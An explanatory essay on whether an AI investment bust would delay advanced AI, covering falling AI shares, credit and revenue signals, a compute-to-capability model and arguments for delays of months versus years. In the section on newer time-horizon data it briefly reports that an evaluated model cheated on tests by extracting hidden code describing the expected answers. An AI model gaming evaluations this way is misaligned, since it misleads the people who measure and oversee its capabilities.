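# Would an AI investment bust delay advanced AI?

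## What an AI investment bust is and how money becomes AI progress

An AI investment bust is a lasting fall in the money available to AI companies and their suppliers, large enough to make them spend less than they had planned. A bust might delay advanced AI because the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing power (compute), which is expensive. People who have thought about it disagree on whether the delay would last months or years. AI shares have been falling since soon after 6 October 2026, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite stock index reached a record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The selling was continuing in early December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Yet the companies that buy most of the chips had not cut their plans. Kitson (2026) reported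 in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled at the end of October that they would keep spending.

### Four events that share one name

"Bust" can mean a fall in valuations, a credit crunch, a revenue shortfall or a cut in spending. These often happen together, but any of them can happen without the others.

A fall in valuations means that investors will pay less for a claim on a company's future profits, even if nothing is wrong with the business. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI stock sell-off* (2026) gives figures for the biggest AI spenders, though the firm is an investment platform with a commercial interest in people buying shares. Over a year, these companies' expected earnings per share rose from $16.5 to $20.2, while the price investors paid for each dollar of those earnings fell from $27 to $21. The average share therefore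 lost about 5% of its price, although expected profits had grown by more than a fifth. This fall took no money out of the companies' accounts. A company that pays for its chips out of sales can withstand a lower share price for a long time, but one that relies on selling new shares has a problem immediately.

In a credit crunch, lenders refuse to lend or ask for much more in return, even from borrowers they used to accept. CoreWeave is the obvious place to look for one because it is a "neocloud", a smaller firm that rents out AI chips and usually buys them with borrowed money. By 25 November the yield on its bonds due in 2031 had reached almost 18%, according to CNA. Someone who bought the bonds at that yield would earn almost 18% a year if CoreWeave paid in full, so the company would probably have to offer roughly that much on new bonds. The price of insurance against default had also hit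 records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A record price is a weaker sign of a crunch than an 18% yield, because the price of insuring a very safe borrower can hit a record while that borrower can still borrow cheaply.

A revenue shortfall means customers pay less than the companies had counted on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annualized revenue is the current pace of sales scaled up to a year. OpenAI's version adds a yearly projection of recent usage to the revenue from active subscriptions, so it isn't money already booked. The miss matters mainly because OpenAI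 has promised to pay around $750 billion for compute by the end of the decade. The company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which gives it more time to meet those commitments.

Only a cut in spending slows progress directly, because companies then order fewer chips, postpone or cancel data centres, or shrink their research budgets. A market crash doesn't make existing chips any slower, so the other three events slow AI only if they lead to a spending cut. As of late 2026, investors expected a cut but had not yet seen one. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reported that five large technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double the amount a year earlier. In a Bank of America survey it cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one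 of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

A cut to a company's spending forecast may not signal the start of a bust. In October, Microsoft reduced its forecast of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed the cut to a delay in rented chip capacity and expected spending to accelerate once that capacity arrived, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay* (2026).

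The four events can trigger one another. If a company's share price falls, it raises less by selling shares and relies more on lenders. If lenders then become less willing to lend, firms that were building with borrowed money stop building, and their suppliers lose sales. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, draw on an older tradition in economics, associated with Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky, in which credit turns excitement about a new technology into a boom and then turns disappointment into a crisis. They think this tradition applies to AI to the extent that debt pays for the chips, or that suppliers and customers finance one another. PYMNTS's figures suggest that outside money already matters, because the five companies together spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its own spending. But PYMNTS notes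 that drawing on reserves or borrowing does not by itself show financial strain.

Wang and Chen also warn against treating AI as a single asset. Chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre builders, model developers and application start-ups have different customers and debts, and one layer can be in trouble while the next is sound. How much a bust would delay advanced AI depends heavily on which layer fails. A wave of bankruptcies among companies whose applications add little to other firms' models would barely change the number of chips in the world. But if the hyperscalers (the largest owners of cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) cut their orders, this would affect everyone downstream.

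### What counts as a crash

A usable threshold for share prices comes from *Bubbles for Fama*, in which the economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You count a crash when prices fall by at least 40% within two years after a steep run-up. AI chip shares had met that threshold by late November 2026, when CNA reported that the Philadelphia index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record. The Nasdaq-100, which covers large companies of many kinds, had briefly been down 20%.

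The attraction of the definition is that anyone can check it against a price chart. It leaves open whether the earlier prices were too high, which is what people usually mean when they ask about a bubble. Wang and Chen set out the standard way of putting that question. The price of an asset at time *t* is the sum of two parts,

P_t = F_t + B_t,

where F_t is the value today of the cash that the asset will bring in, and B_t, the bubble, is whatever buyers pay on top because they expect to sell to someone else for more. A price can fall by 40% because B_t vanishes, or because news about the business lowers F_t, or through some mixture. The chart looks the same in each case, and since nobody observes F_t directly, every claim about a bubble rests on a model of future profits that others can dispute. Nor does a steep rise settle it in advance. Wang and Chen cite Greenwood and his colleagues for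 the finding that sharp run-ups in an industry make a crash more likely without necessarily lowering the average return.

We can ask whether a bust would delay advanced AI without settling whether AI is in a bubble, because the funding would be lost whether or not earlier prices were justified. A crash in share prices is neither enough for an AI investment bust nor strictly required for one. Share prices could halve while the hyperscalers kept building with revenue from their own sales, or share prices could hold up reasonably well while lenders stopped lending to the neoclouds.

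### Following a dollar

AI funding comes from shareholders, lenders and paying customers. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have relied heavily on shareholders. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion in its public offering. Share prices can fall within seconds, but funding falls more slowly because a company keeps the money it has already raised. A crash threatens its next funding round or bond sale, either of which may be months away.

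An investor's dollar goes to a lab, which typically pays it to a cloud company that owns or rents the machines. These contracts run years ahead, as OpenAI's commitments do. The cloud company then orders chips and memory and joins a queue for them. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), an Italian article on a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, customers have booked nearly all the memory meant for AI systems in 2027 and 2028. A new customer who orders in December 2026 could therefore wait one or two years. The queue also softens a bust at first, because while it lasts, the next buyer takes the place of any who drops out, and the factories make as many parts as before.

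The chips need a building with electricity. A large data centre typically takes about one to two years to build, though some go up faster. Power can take longer. According to Key4biz, a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, which is why several American projects are trying to generate their own electricity. Companies start these steps in parallel, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the separate waits. Still, a great deal of planned capacity is still unfinished at any moment. By mid-2026, the five largest American hyperscalers had signed about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

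Once the machines are running, developers use them for experiments, then for a large training run, and then to serve the finished model to customers. A large training run lasts weeks to months, and refining and testing the model before release takes more time.

In total, it usually takes perhaps one to three years for a funding decision to lead to a better model. This is a rough estimate, and construction times vary a lot from site to site. Hargreaves Lansdown attributes the rapid growth of cloud revenue in autumn 2026 to investment made over the previous couple of years, which suggests a similar lag. So if a lender turned down a new data centre in December 2026, the resulting shortfall in chips would mostly come in 2028, and the loss of the model that would have been trained on them would come later.

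A bust can affect AI progress much faster in one case, when a lab uses investors' money to pay its monthly bills for rented compute and salaries. If that money stops, the lab has to cut back within months. But the company that rents out the chips still has them, and will look for another customer.

### What the chips are for

A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on a large body of data or tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes initial training from the refinement that follows it, called post-training. It reports that a growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training, although more compute in initial training still helps. Experiments are smaller runs that researchers use to decide which changes of method to include in the next big run. Serving means running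 the finished model to answer users.

AI progress depends on the compute used to serve models to customers as well as the compute used to train them. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now let a model use extra compute while it answers, so that it works through intermediate steps before giving its result, with especially large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A lab short of chips may therefore have to offer its customers a weaker product from the same model.

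Experiments, training and serving users largely share the same pool of machines. Serving brings in revenue now, while experiments may lead to a better model next year. When money runs short, a lab can limit its free users, postpone a big training run, or tell its researchers to try fewer ideas. How much a cut of a given size harms progress depends on which of these the lab chooses.

The compute stock is all the AI chips in working order at a given time, while purchases are what companies add to it in a year. Researchers work with the stock, but headlines about capital expenditure describe the purchases. The stock can keep growing even when purchases fall sharply, as long as companies still buy more than wears out. However, much of the spending goes on equipment that will need replacing fairly soon. About three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital expenditure in the September quarter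 went on what Hood called "short-lived assets", such as memory chips and storage, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

How reliably more compute leads to better AI is debatable. Bengio and colleagues call the hundreds of billions of dollars of announced data centres a bet that computing power will remain important. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, perhaps because of a shortage of data or energy, that it continues at its recent pace, or that it speeds up dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. If data or electricity is already the tightest limit, losing some of the money would slow progress less than the size of the loss suggests.

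### What a delay is

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing most intellectual work as well as people do. The level has to be specific enough to tell when AI has reached it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described coding ability by the length of task an AI agent can reliably complete, measured in a human programmer's time. That length was about half an hour for some tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A milestone on that scale might be a task that takes a programmer a month.

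A bust delays AI if AI reaches a given milestone later than it would have without the bust. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the bust, so any figure for the delay is an estimate. If a crash persuades forecasters that AI was never as close as they thought, they will lengthen their timelines, but that revision is not itself a delay.

The length of a slowdown is not the length of the delay, either. Suppose progress runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *Y* years and then returns to normal. A milestone that lies beyond the slow period arrives

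(1 − s) × Y

years late. Two years at half speed cost one year; two years at three-quarters speed cost six months. If the field afterwards moves faster than it otherwise would have, because postponed projects all restart at once, some of the loss comes back. If research teams have broken up and the pace stays low, the delay keeps growing, and the most distant milestones suffer most. The lags in the chain matter here too. A milestone that AI would otherwise reach in 2027 depends mostly on chips that companies have already installed or ordered, and a bust that began in late 2026 could do little to put it off unless labs ran out of money to use them.

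Whether a bust would delay advanced AI therefore depends on whether a fall in the markets reduces spending on compute, and whether lower spending slows AI progress.

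## The case that a bust would delay advanced AI by years

People who expect a long delay reason that AI capability has grown with compute and compute has grown with investment, so AI progress would slow if a bust stopped investment from growing. One reader made this argument in the comments on a post about AI share prices by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The reader thought that compute and algorithms had improved exponentially because the money and the number of people in the field had grown exponentially, and that a crash would stop the growth in money and probably in people.

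The same reader thought that AI depends on investment more than earlier technologies did, and compared it with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it, so having less money would probably not have slowed the iPhone's development much. Frontier labs, by contrast, can use far more money than they have. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to spend several times as much on compute as it holds in cash.

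Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot for as long as it lasted. He thought share prices could crash without such a fall, but found this less plausible than when he wrote the post, because companies had since borrowed more to pay for compute and were spending more relative to their revenues. He added that past investment had locked in perhaps a couple of years of compute growth. This persuaded the reader that one part of the argument was less likely: a spiral in which lower investment weakens AI progress and weaker progress puts off investors.

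Bengio and colleagues make a more cautious version of the case, without estimating how long the delay would be. They put the compute for a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion, while many businesses still struggle to adopt AI. If the investments fail to earn revenue, they write, companies may cut them sharply. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and that growth would then slow substantially, leaving progress more dependent on better algorithms. They think the chip industry could support the trend until 2030 if investment continues, and they call the doubt about investment a major reason why future capabilities are uncertain. They also include a scenario from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls before 2030, with a significant drop in investment as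 one possible cause.

### A model of compute and capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to calculate how long a bust would delay advanced AI. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

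The model starts from two equations. The first makes the time horizon depend on training compute and algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon in minutes. C is the compute used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to older methods. If A doubles, a lab gets the same result from half the compute. F is whatever function converts "effective compute", A times C, into a time horizon.

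The second equation describes how algorithms improve. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves over time *t*, and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster efficiency improves with more experimental compute. The exponent β (beta) measures how much past progress slows further improvement as ideas get harder to find. The equation has no term for the number of researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck, so a lab can't make up for missing chips by hiring.

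Write g with a subscript for the growth rate of each quantity, measured in natural logarithms so that equal percentage changes count equally. The first equation then gives

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

The next step is to replace g_A, which is hard to observe, with the growth of experimental compute. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this fraction settles down. When algorithms run ahead, A^β grows faster than E^λ and pulls g_A back down, and when they fall behind, the reverse happens. The fraction stops changing once β × g_A equals λ × g_E, so in this steady state g_A = (λ/β) × g_E. If labs also keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions,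 both grow at the same rate g, and

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times as much training compute would raise the horizon about 2.8-fold if algorithms did not improve. If experimental compute also rose tenfold and algorithms had time to improve in response, the horizon would rise about 7.7-fold. In this model, losing chips therefore slows progress both because labs train smaller models and because they find fewer algorithmic improvements.

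### Testing the link between compute and time horizon

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of very different sizes that its developer trained in much the same way.

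They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks less carefully than METR normally would. They then fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

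The line flattened somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same body of text. The ratio of data to model size therefore varied, and some models used their compute less efficiently than others. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating how much compute an efficiently trained model would have needed to reach the same training error, which raised the R² to 0.949.

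This is decent evidence for a steady relation over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. A curve that bends downwards fits the data slightly better than a straight line. The test also deliberately holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether researchers with less compute would find better algorithms more slowly, a link that accounts for about half of the growth in the model.

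The historical trend can't settle this either. Compute, research staff and time horizons all grew exponentially over the same years, so their growth rates would look proportional even if compute had contributed less to longer time horizons than the model assumes.

### What a permanent slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps rising as it did from 2018 to 2025.

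AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years late. The delay is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability on a task well after it reaches 50%, so more of the progress towards 80% falls in the slow period. Harder milestones are delayed more for the same reason. The delays are longer still if γ declines as compute grows, and the bend in the data is some evidence that it does. In that case, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late, compared with two years in the main forecast.

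In OpenAI's forecast, the company is still growing, and Whitfill and colleagues call the exercise primarily illustrative. The forecast is relevant to a bust because it shows how a modest change in growth can add up to years of delay if the old growth rate never returns.

The time-horizon data end in 2025, and progress has been faster since. In January 2026 one of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. METR has also found newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. In November METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart, with much longer and more open-ended tasks.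 Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts of AI progress such as METR's overstate progress on real work. He compared them with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. In that data, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

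If the faster trend holds, AI might reach a one-month horizon before 2028, and a slowdown that began in 2028 would be too late to delay it. But if Naam is right about real research, the most important milestones are further off, so a slowdown is more likely to delay them.

### From a temporary bust to a delay

A bust may be sharper than the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast, but it may also end. The earlier delay formula then gives (1 − f) × S years, where *f* is the fraction of normal speed at which progress runs and *S* is the length of the bust in years. The model supplies a value for f, because it makes the speed of progress proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute normally grows 4x a year and a bust reduces this to 1.5x, then

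f = ln 1.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.29

and a two-year bust causes a delay of 0.71 × 2, or about 1.4 years. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies. Over two normal years compute would have grown 16-fold, but during the bust it grows only 2.25-fold. At the end labs have about a seventh of the compute they would otherwise have had, and at 4x a year it takes 1.4 years to grow sevenfold. With the fivefold growth that Bengio and colleagues report for the largest training runs, the delay would be 1.5 years.

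The delay depends much more on how long the bust lasts and what follows it. The table gives the delay under several assumptions, all starting from a trend of 4x growth a year.

| Compute growth in the bust | Length of the bust | Growth afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 2 years | 4x a year | 1.4 years |
| 1.5x a year | 4 years | 4x a year | 2.8 years |
| None | 2 years | 4x a year | 2 years |
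| 1.5x a year | 2 years | 6x a year for two years, then 4x | 0.8 years |
| 1.5x a year | 2 years | 3x a year permanently | 2.6 years, for a milestone that was five years away |

Faster growth after the two-year bust could eventually remove the delay. Compute would have to grow 6x a year for almost five years to return to its old path, and milestones after that point would arrive on time. If growth instead settles at 3x a year, later milestones are delayed by more. The case for a delay of several years therefore depends on a long bust, or on investment growing more slowly even after the bust ends.

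A trend of 4x a year may overstate how fast compute would grow without a bust. OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow from about 2028. If compute would otherwise have grown only 2.5x a year, a bust that cut growth to 1.5x a year for two years would set compute back by about 1.1 years.

These calculations concern growth in the compute that labs use for research, not in spending. A drop in capital expenditure from its 2026 level wouldn't by itself reduce compute growth to 1.5x a year, because the total stock of compute can grow even while purchases fall, and new chips do more computation per dollar. But a lab that needs revenue quickly might move machines from research to serving paying customers, and its research compute would then grow more slowly than its total compute.

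The formula is also a poor guide if research compute shrinks, because the steady-state equation would then imply that algorithms get worse. In reality, labs would keep the methods they had already found.

### The assumptions behind a long delay

The result depends heavily on the assumption of no software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves AI research fast enough to speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by making compute the only input to algorithmic research, and they say their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins. If AI systems could find better algorithms with the chips already installed, a bust would delay advanced AI much less than the formula implies.

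Recent data on Anthropic is some evidence against this assumption. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. This could still be consistent with the model, which also counts experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

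Leaving human researchers out of the model matters less. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both people and compute, with about two-thirds of the weight on people. In that version, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main version. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had been growing only about 1.6x a year, far more slowly than its compute. If a bust also stopped hiring, as the commenter on Todd's post expected, staff growth would no longer offset even this small part of the slowdown.

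AI could change this result by doing researchers' work. If the combined research labour of people and AI grew 4x a year, as fast as compute, then under the same equation, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by only about a third. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so their numbers might not keep growing that fast in a bust.

The model also assumes that algorithmic progress quickly reaches a new steady state when compute growth changes. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half the adjustment takes months while compute is growing very fast, and slightly longer in a slowdown. The assumption therefore causes a small error in a forecast for the 2030s, but a larger one in a forecast for a bust that lasts a year or two.

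In the underlying equation, algorithmic improvement slows gradually during a bust, but the delay formula assumes that it drops from 4x to 1.5x a year as soon as the bust begins. If λ and β are both 1, which is close to the estimated ratio of 0.95, algorithms are still improving at a rate of about 2.2x a year after the first year and 1.8x after the second. When a two-year bust ends, training compute is 1.4 years behind its old path, but algorithms are only 0.8 years behind, so effective compute is about 1.1 years behind. For a one-year bust, the lag at the end is about half a year, compared with 0.7 years in the formula. The rest of the delay builds up after growth has recovered, because researchers still have less experimental compute than they would have had without the bust. Milestones soon after a short bust are therefore delayed less than the formula predicts, and only distant ones are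 delayed by the full amount.

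## The case that a bust would delay it by months

People who expect a short delay agree that AI progress depends on compute but doubt a bust would take much of it away. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought in *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2025) that a large fall in AI share prices would usually have little lasting effect, although it "would presumably slow down progress slightly". He gave about a 25% chance that the Nasdaq would fall by 20% and stay down for six months at some point in the next few years, and would probably buy more shares if it did.

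Mowshowitz argued that share prices can fall a long way without anything going wrong with AI. Prices reflect some chance that AI transforms the economy, so they drop when investors think that chance has shrunk. Investors can also sell by mistake, as he thought they did over the Chinese company DeepSeek, when the news should have raised prices if anything. He allowed that a fall might reflect a real slowdown in AI if it was caused by worse prospects for AI's abilities, AI companies' profits or the whole economy.

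One commenter on the post asked how a crisis could have "at most modest effects" on when dangerous superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives, when labs rely on raising huge sums to build data centres and pay people who produce training data. Mowshowitz's point about share prices doesn't fully answer this, because the commenter was worried about labs losing funding. Arguing for a short delay therefore requires showing that AI would keep advancing even if companies spent less on chips.

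### Chips that companies already own

If companies buy fewer chips, the ones they already own keep running. Suppose they buy 1 unit of compute in the first year, then 2, 4 and 8 in the next three, so that they own 15 units. The table shows what happens in the fifth year. The last column gives the delay at the end of that year, assuming that total compute normally grows by 107% a year.

| Purchases in the fifth year | Compute stock | Growth in the stock | Delay so far |
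|---|---|---|---|
| Double to 16 | 31 | 107% | None |
| Stay at 8 | 23 | 53% | 5 months |
| Fall by half to 4 | 19 | 27% | 8 months |
| Fall by three-quarters to 2 | 17 | 13% | 10 months |

Even a company that cuts its purchases by three-quarters ends the year with more compute than it had at the start. Doubling is a plausible assumption, since the five large technology companies in PYMNTS's figures had more than doubled their capital expenditure in a year.

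The delay keeps growing after the cut, though, unless purchases rebound. Suppose purchases fall to 4 units for one year and then resume doubling. Purchases would be 4, 8 and 16 instead of 16, 32 and 64, so they would stay two years behind the old path, and the stock would gradually fall almost two years behind too. To return to the old path within a year, companies would have to buy 44 units, eleven times as many as in the year of the cut. If purchases stay at 8 for one year and then resume doubling, the delay grows from five months towards a year. The existing stock therefore limits the delay to near milestones much more than to distant ones.

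Old chips also wear out or cost too much to run. If every chip in the example lasted four years, companies would retire 1 unit in the fifth year, then 2, 4 and 8 in the next three years. If they kept buying only 4 units a year, the stock would rise from 15 to 18 and then 20, stay there for a year, and then fall to 16. The losses are small at first because a fast-growing stock consists mostly of new chips. In the example, 12 of the 15 units are less than two years old.

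Better chips would lessen the slowdown in compute growth. The table counts units of compute, but companies set budgets in dollars. If a dollar bought 40% more compute than a year earlier, a frozen budget would increase the stock of compute by 75% instead of 53%, and a halved budget would increase it by 37% instead of 27%. In a bust, chipmakers short of customers might also cut their prices.

Owners keep a chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. In 2025 some investors worried that Nvidia's new chips would quickly make its older ones worthless. Mowshowitz replied that a better chip doesn't make a worse one useless unless there are so many chips that the old one no longer covers its running costs. Rents were consistent with his view for most of 2026. In late October, two weeks into the sell-off in AI shares, even Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than in January,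 according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for the newer H200 had risen 160%. The figures came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI but used prices recorded by an outside firm, the price tracker Ornn. They show that old chips were still in demand despite the fall in share prices.

Because of orders already placed, a cut in investment would take time to affect the supply of compute. Todd thinks that further advances in AI might attract new investment before then. The delay to advanced AI would be short only if investment rebounded like this.

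### Cheap compute for the labs

A glut of chips might even help the labs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that an AI slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies. The data centres that serve AI users cost far more than training and research, and they need years of use to pay for themselves. If demand is lower than expected, their owners have too many chips and must rent them out for less. Labs would then earn less but also pay less for compute, and the commenter thought the two effects might roughly cancel out.

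Another commenter suggested that chip rents could fall close to the cost of electricity and operations, giving research teams cheap compute for at least the three years or so that the chips lasted. With less pressure to release products, researchers might also try designs that need less compute and data. A participant in the discussion under *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a 2025 forum post, offered some support for this. The participant had the impression that about 99% of recent AI investment went into turning language models into products, and doubted that fundamental research had become easier to fund. If so, fundamental research would lose less funding in a bust than the total loss of money suggests. But the participant admitted that this was a vague impression and that AI companies are secretive about their spending.

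The commenter who expected cloud providers to suffer most made two concessions that weaken this case. The first is that labs can cut training and research at short notice, which helps them stay in business but slows AI progress even when compute is cheap. The second is that the technology giants would survive a bust, but labs that lost the giants' support would have less to spend on research.

In November 2026, the market for rented chips began to test the argument. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Chinese-language summary of the report. At a fair for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted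 to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

The evidence for a general glut is still mixed. Ornn's hourly price for Nvidia's B200 chip fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and the research firm SemiAnalysis saw a small recovery afterwards. Most compute is sold under private long-term contracts, so public prices cover a small part of the market.

If the larger falls in rents spread, a lab with an unchanged budget could rent 43% more compute after a 30% fall and 67% more after a 40% fall. At a normal growth rate of 4x a year, compute takes three or four months to grow that much. But the lab must be free to sign new contracts. OpenAI's long-term commitments would limit its savings unless its suppliers agreed to renegotiate. Anthropic and Google have more flexibility with the chips they rent from SpaceX. NOWnews reports that both can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

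Lower rents also don't create any chips, so they give labs more compute only if someone else uses less. They also discourage cloud companies from buying more chips. A glut could therefore help labs for a year or two while slowing the growth in compute they will need later.

The effect of cheap compute also depends on why it is cheap. Mowshowitz saw two ways that Nvidia's Hopper chips, widely used in 2025, could cost almost nothing by 2028. Either the industry would have made so many better chips that only electricity limited compute, or AI would have turned out to have few valuable uses. He found neither plausible. In a bust, weak demand is the likelier cause of a glut, so labs would probably get cheap compute when they were also short of revenue.

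### If the customers leave

Together these arguments suggest that research would continue whether AI customers stay or leave, which is a problem for anyone who expects a long delay. Customers who stay fund research through their payments, and those who leave free up chips that researchers can use.

If a lab uses half its compute to serve customers and loses half of them, it could move the freed chips to research and increase its research compute by 50%, which is about three and a half months of growth at 4x a year. But the lab would also lose those customers' payments and still have to pay for the chips. Even if a cloud company charged only the running costs, someone would have to pay for electricity and technicians, as well as for researchers with experiments worth running.

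The owner of the chips must also prefer research to the alternatives. A cloud company with debts will rent to whoever pays most, perhaps a bank or a film studio. A lab may prefer to give up its spare capacity. NOWnews reports that some AI companies were already trying to get others to take over compute they had agreed to rent. These were not necessarily frontier labs, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still thought the world's computing infrastructure was severely underbuilt. But companies that wanted more research compute at almost any price would not be trying to give it up.

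The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that customers stay but pay less. Paid use of large AI models rose 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending therefore rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. If compute per unit of use had stayed the same, serving customers would have taken 79% more compute and brought in only 8% more money. Labs would have had fewer chips left for research and little extra revenue to rent more.

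In practice the extra compute was probably smaller. The average price can also fall because customers switch to smaller models that need fewer chips, or because labs find cheaper ways to run the same model. EconoTimes attributes the gap to stronger price competition, though one month of data doesn't establish a trend. Still, a price war could leave labs with fewer resources for research even while customers were using more AI than ever.

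### A threefold shortfall by 2031

Another LessWrong commenter considered an optimistic projection in which models by 2031 would use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as the best models available in late 2025. The commenter thought a bubble that burst before then might reduce this by as much as a factor of three, which would still leave roughly 70 to 130 times the 2025 level.

The delay from a threefold shortfall is the time compute normally takes to triple. A rise of 200 to 400 times over five years means growth of about 2.9x to 3.3x a year, so tripling takes 11 or 12 months. The commenter thought the 2025 models used roughly the compute available in 2024. If so, the same rise is spread over six years, which gives slower growth and a delay of 13 to 15 months. The estimate therefore implies a delay of about a year at most, somewhat longer than "months" suggests.

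The commenter's main reason was that one surviving company could pay for most of the projected growth. By 2030 it would need 2 to 4 gigawatts of computing equipment for training and the same amount for serving customers. Revenue of $40–80 billion a year should cover this, and Google had long spent that much on data centres from its own income. Surviving companies could also hire researchers from failed ones and take over their nearly finished data centres. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion is already in the range, but it could shrink if the bust began with customers leaving.

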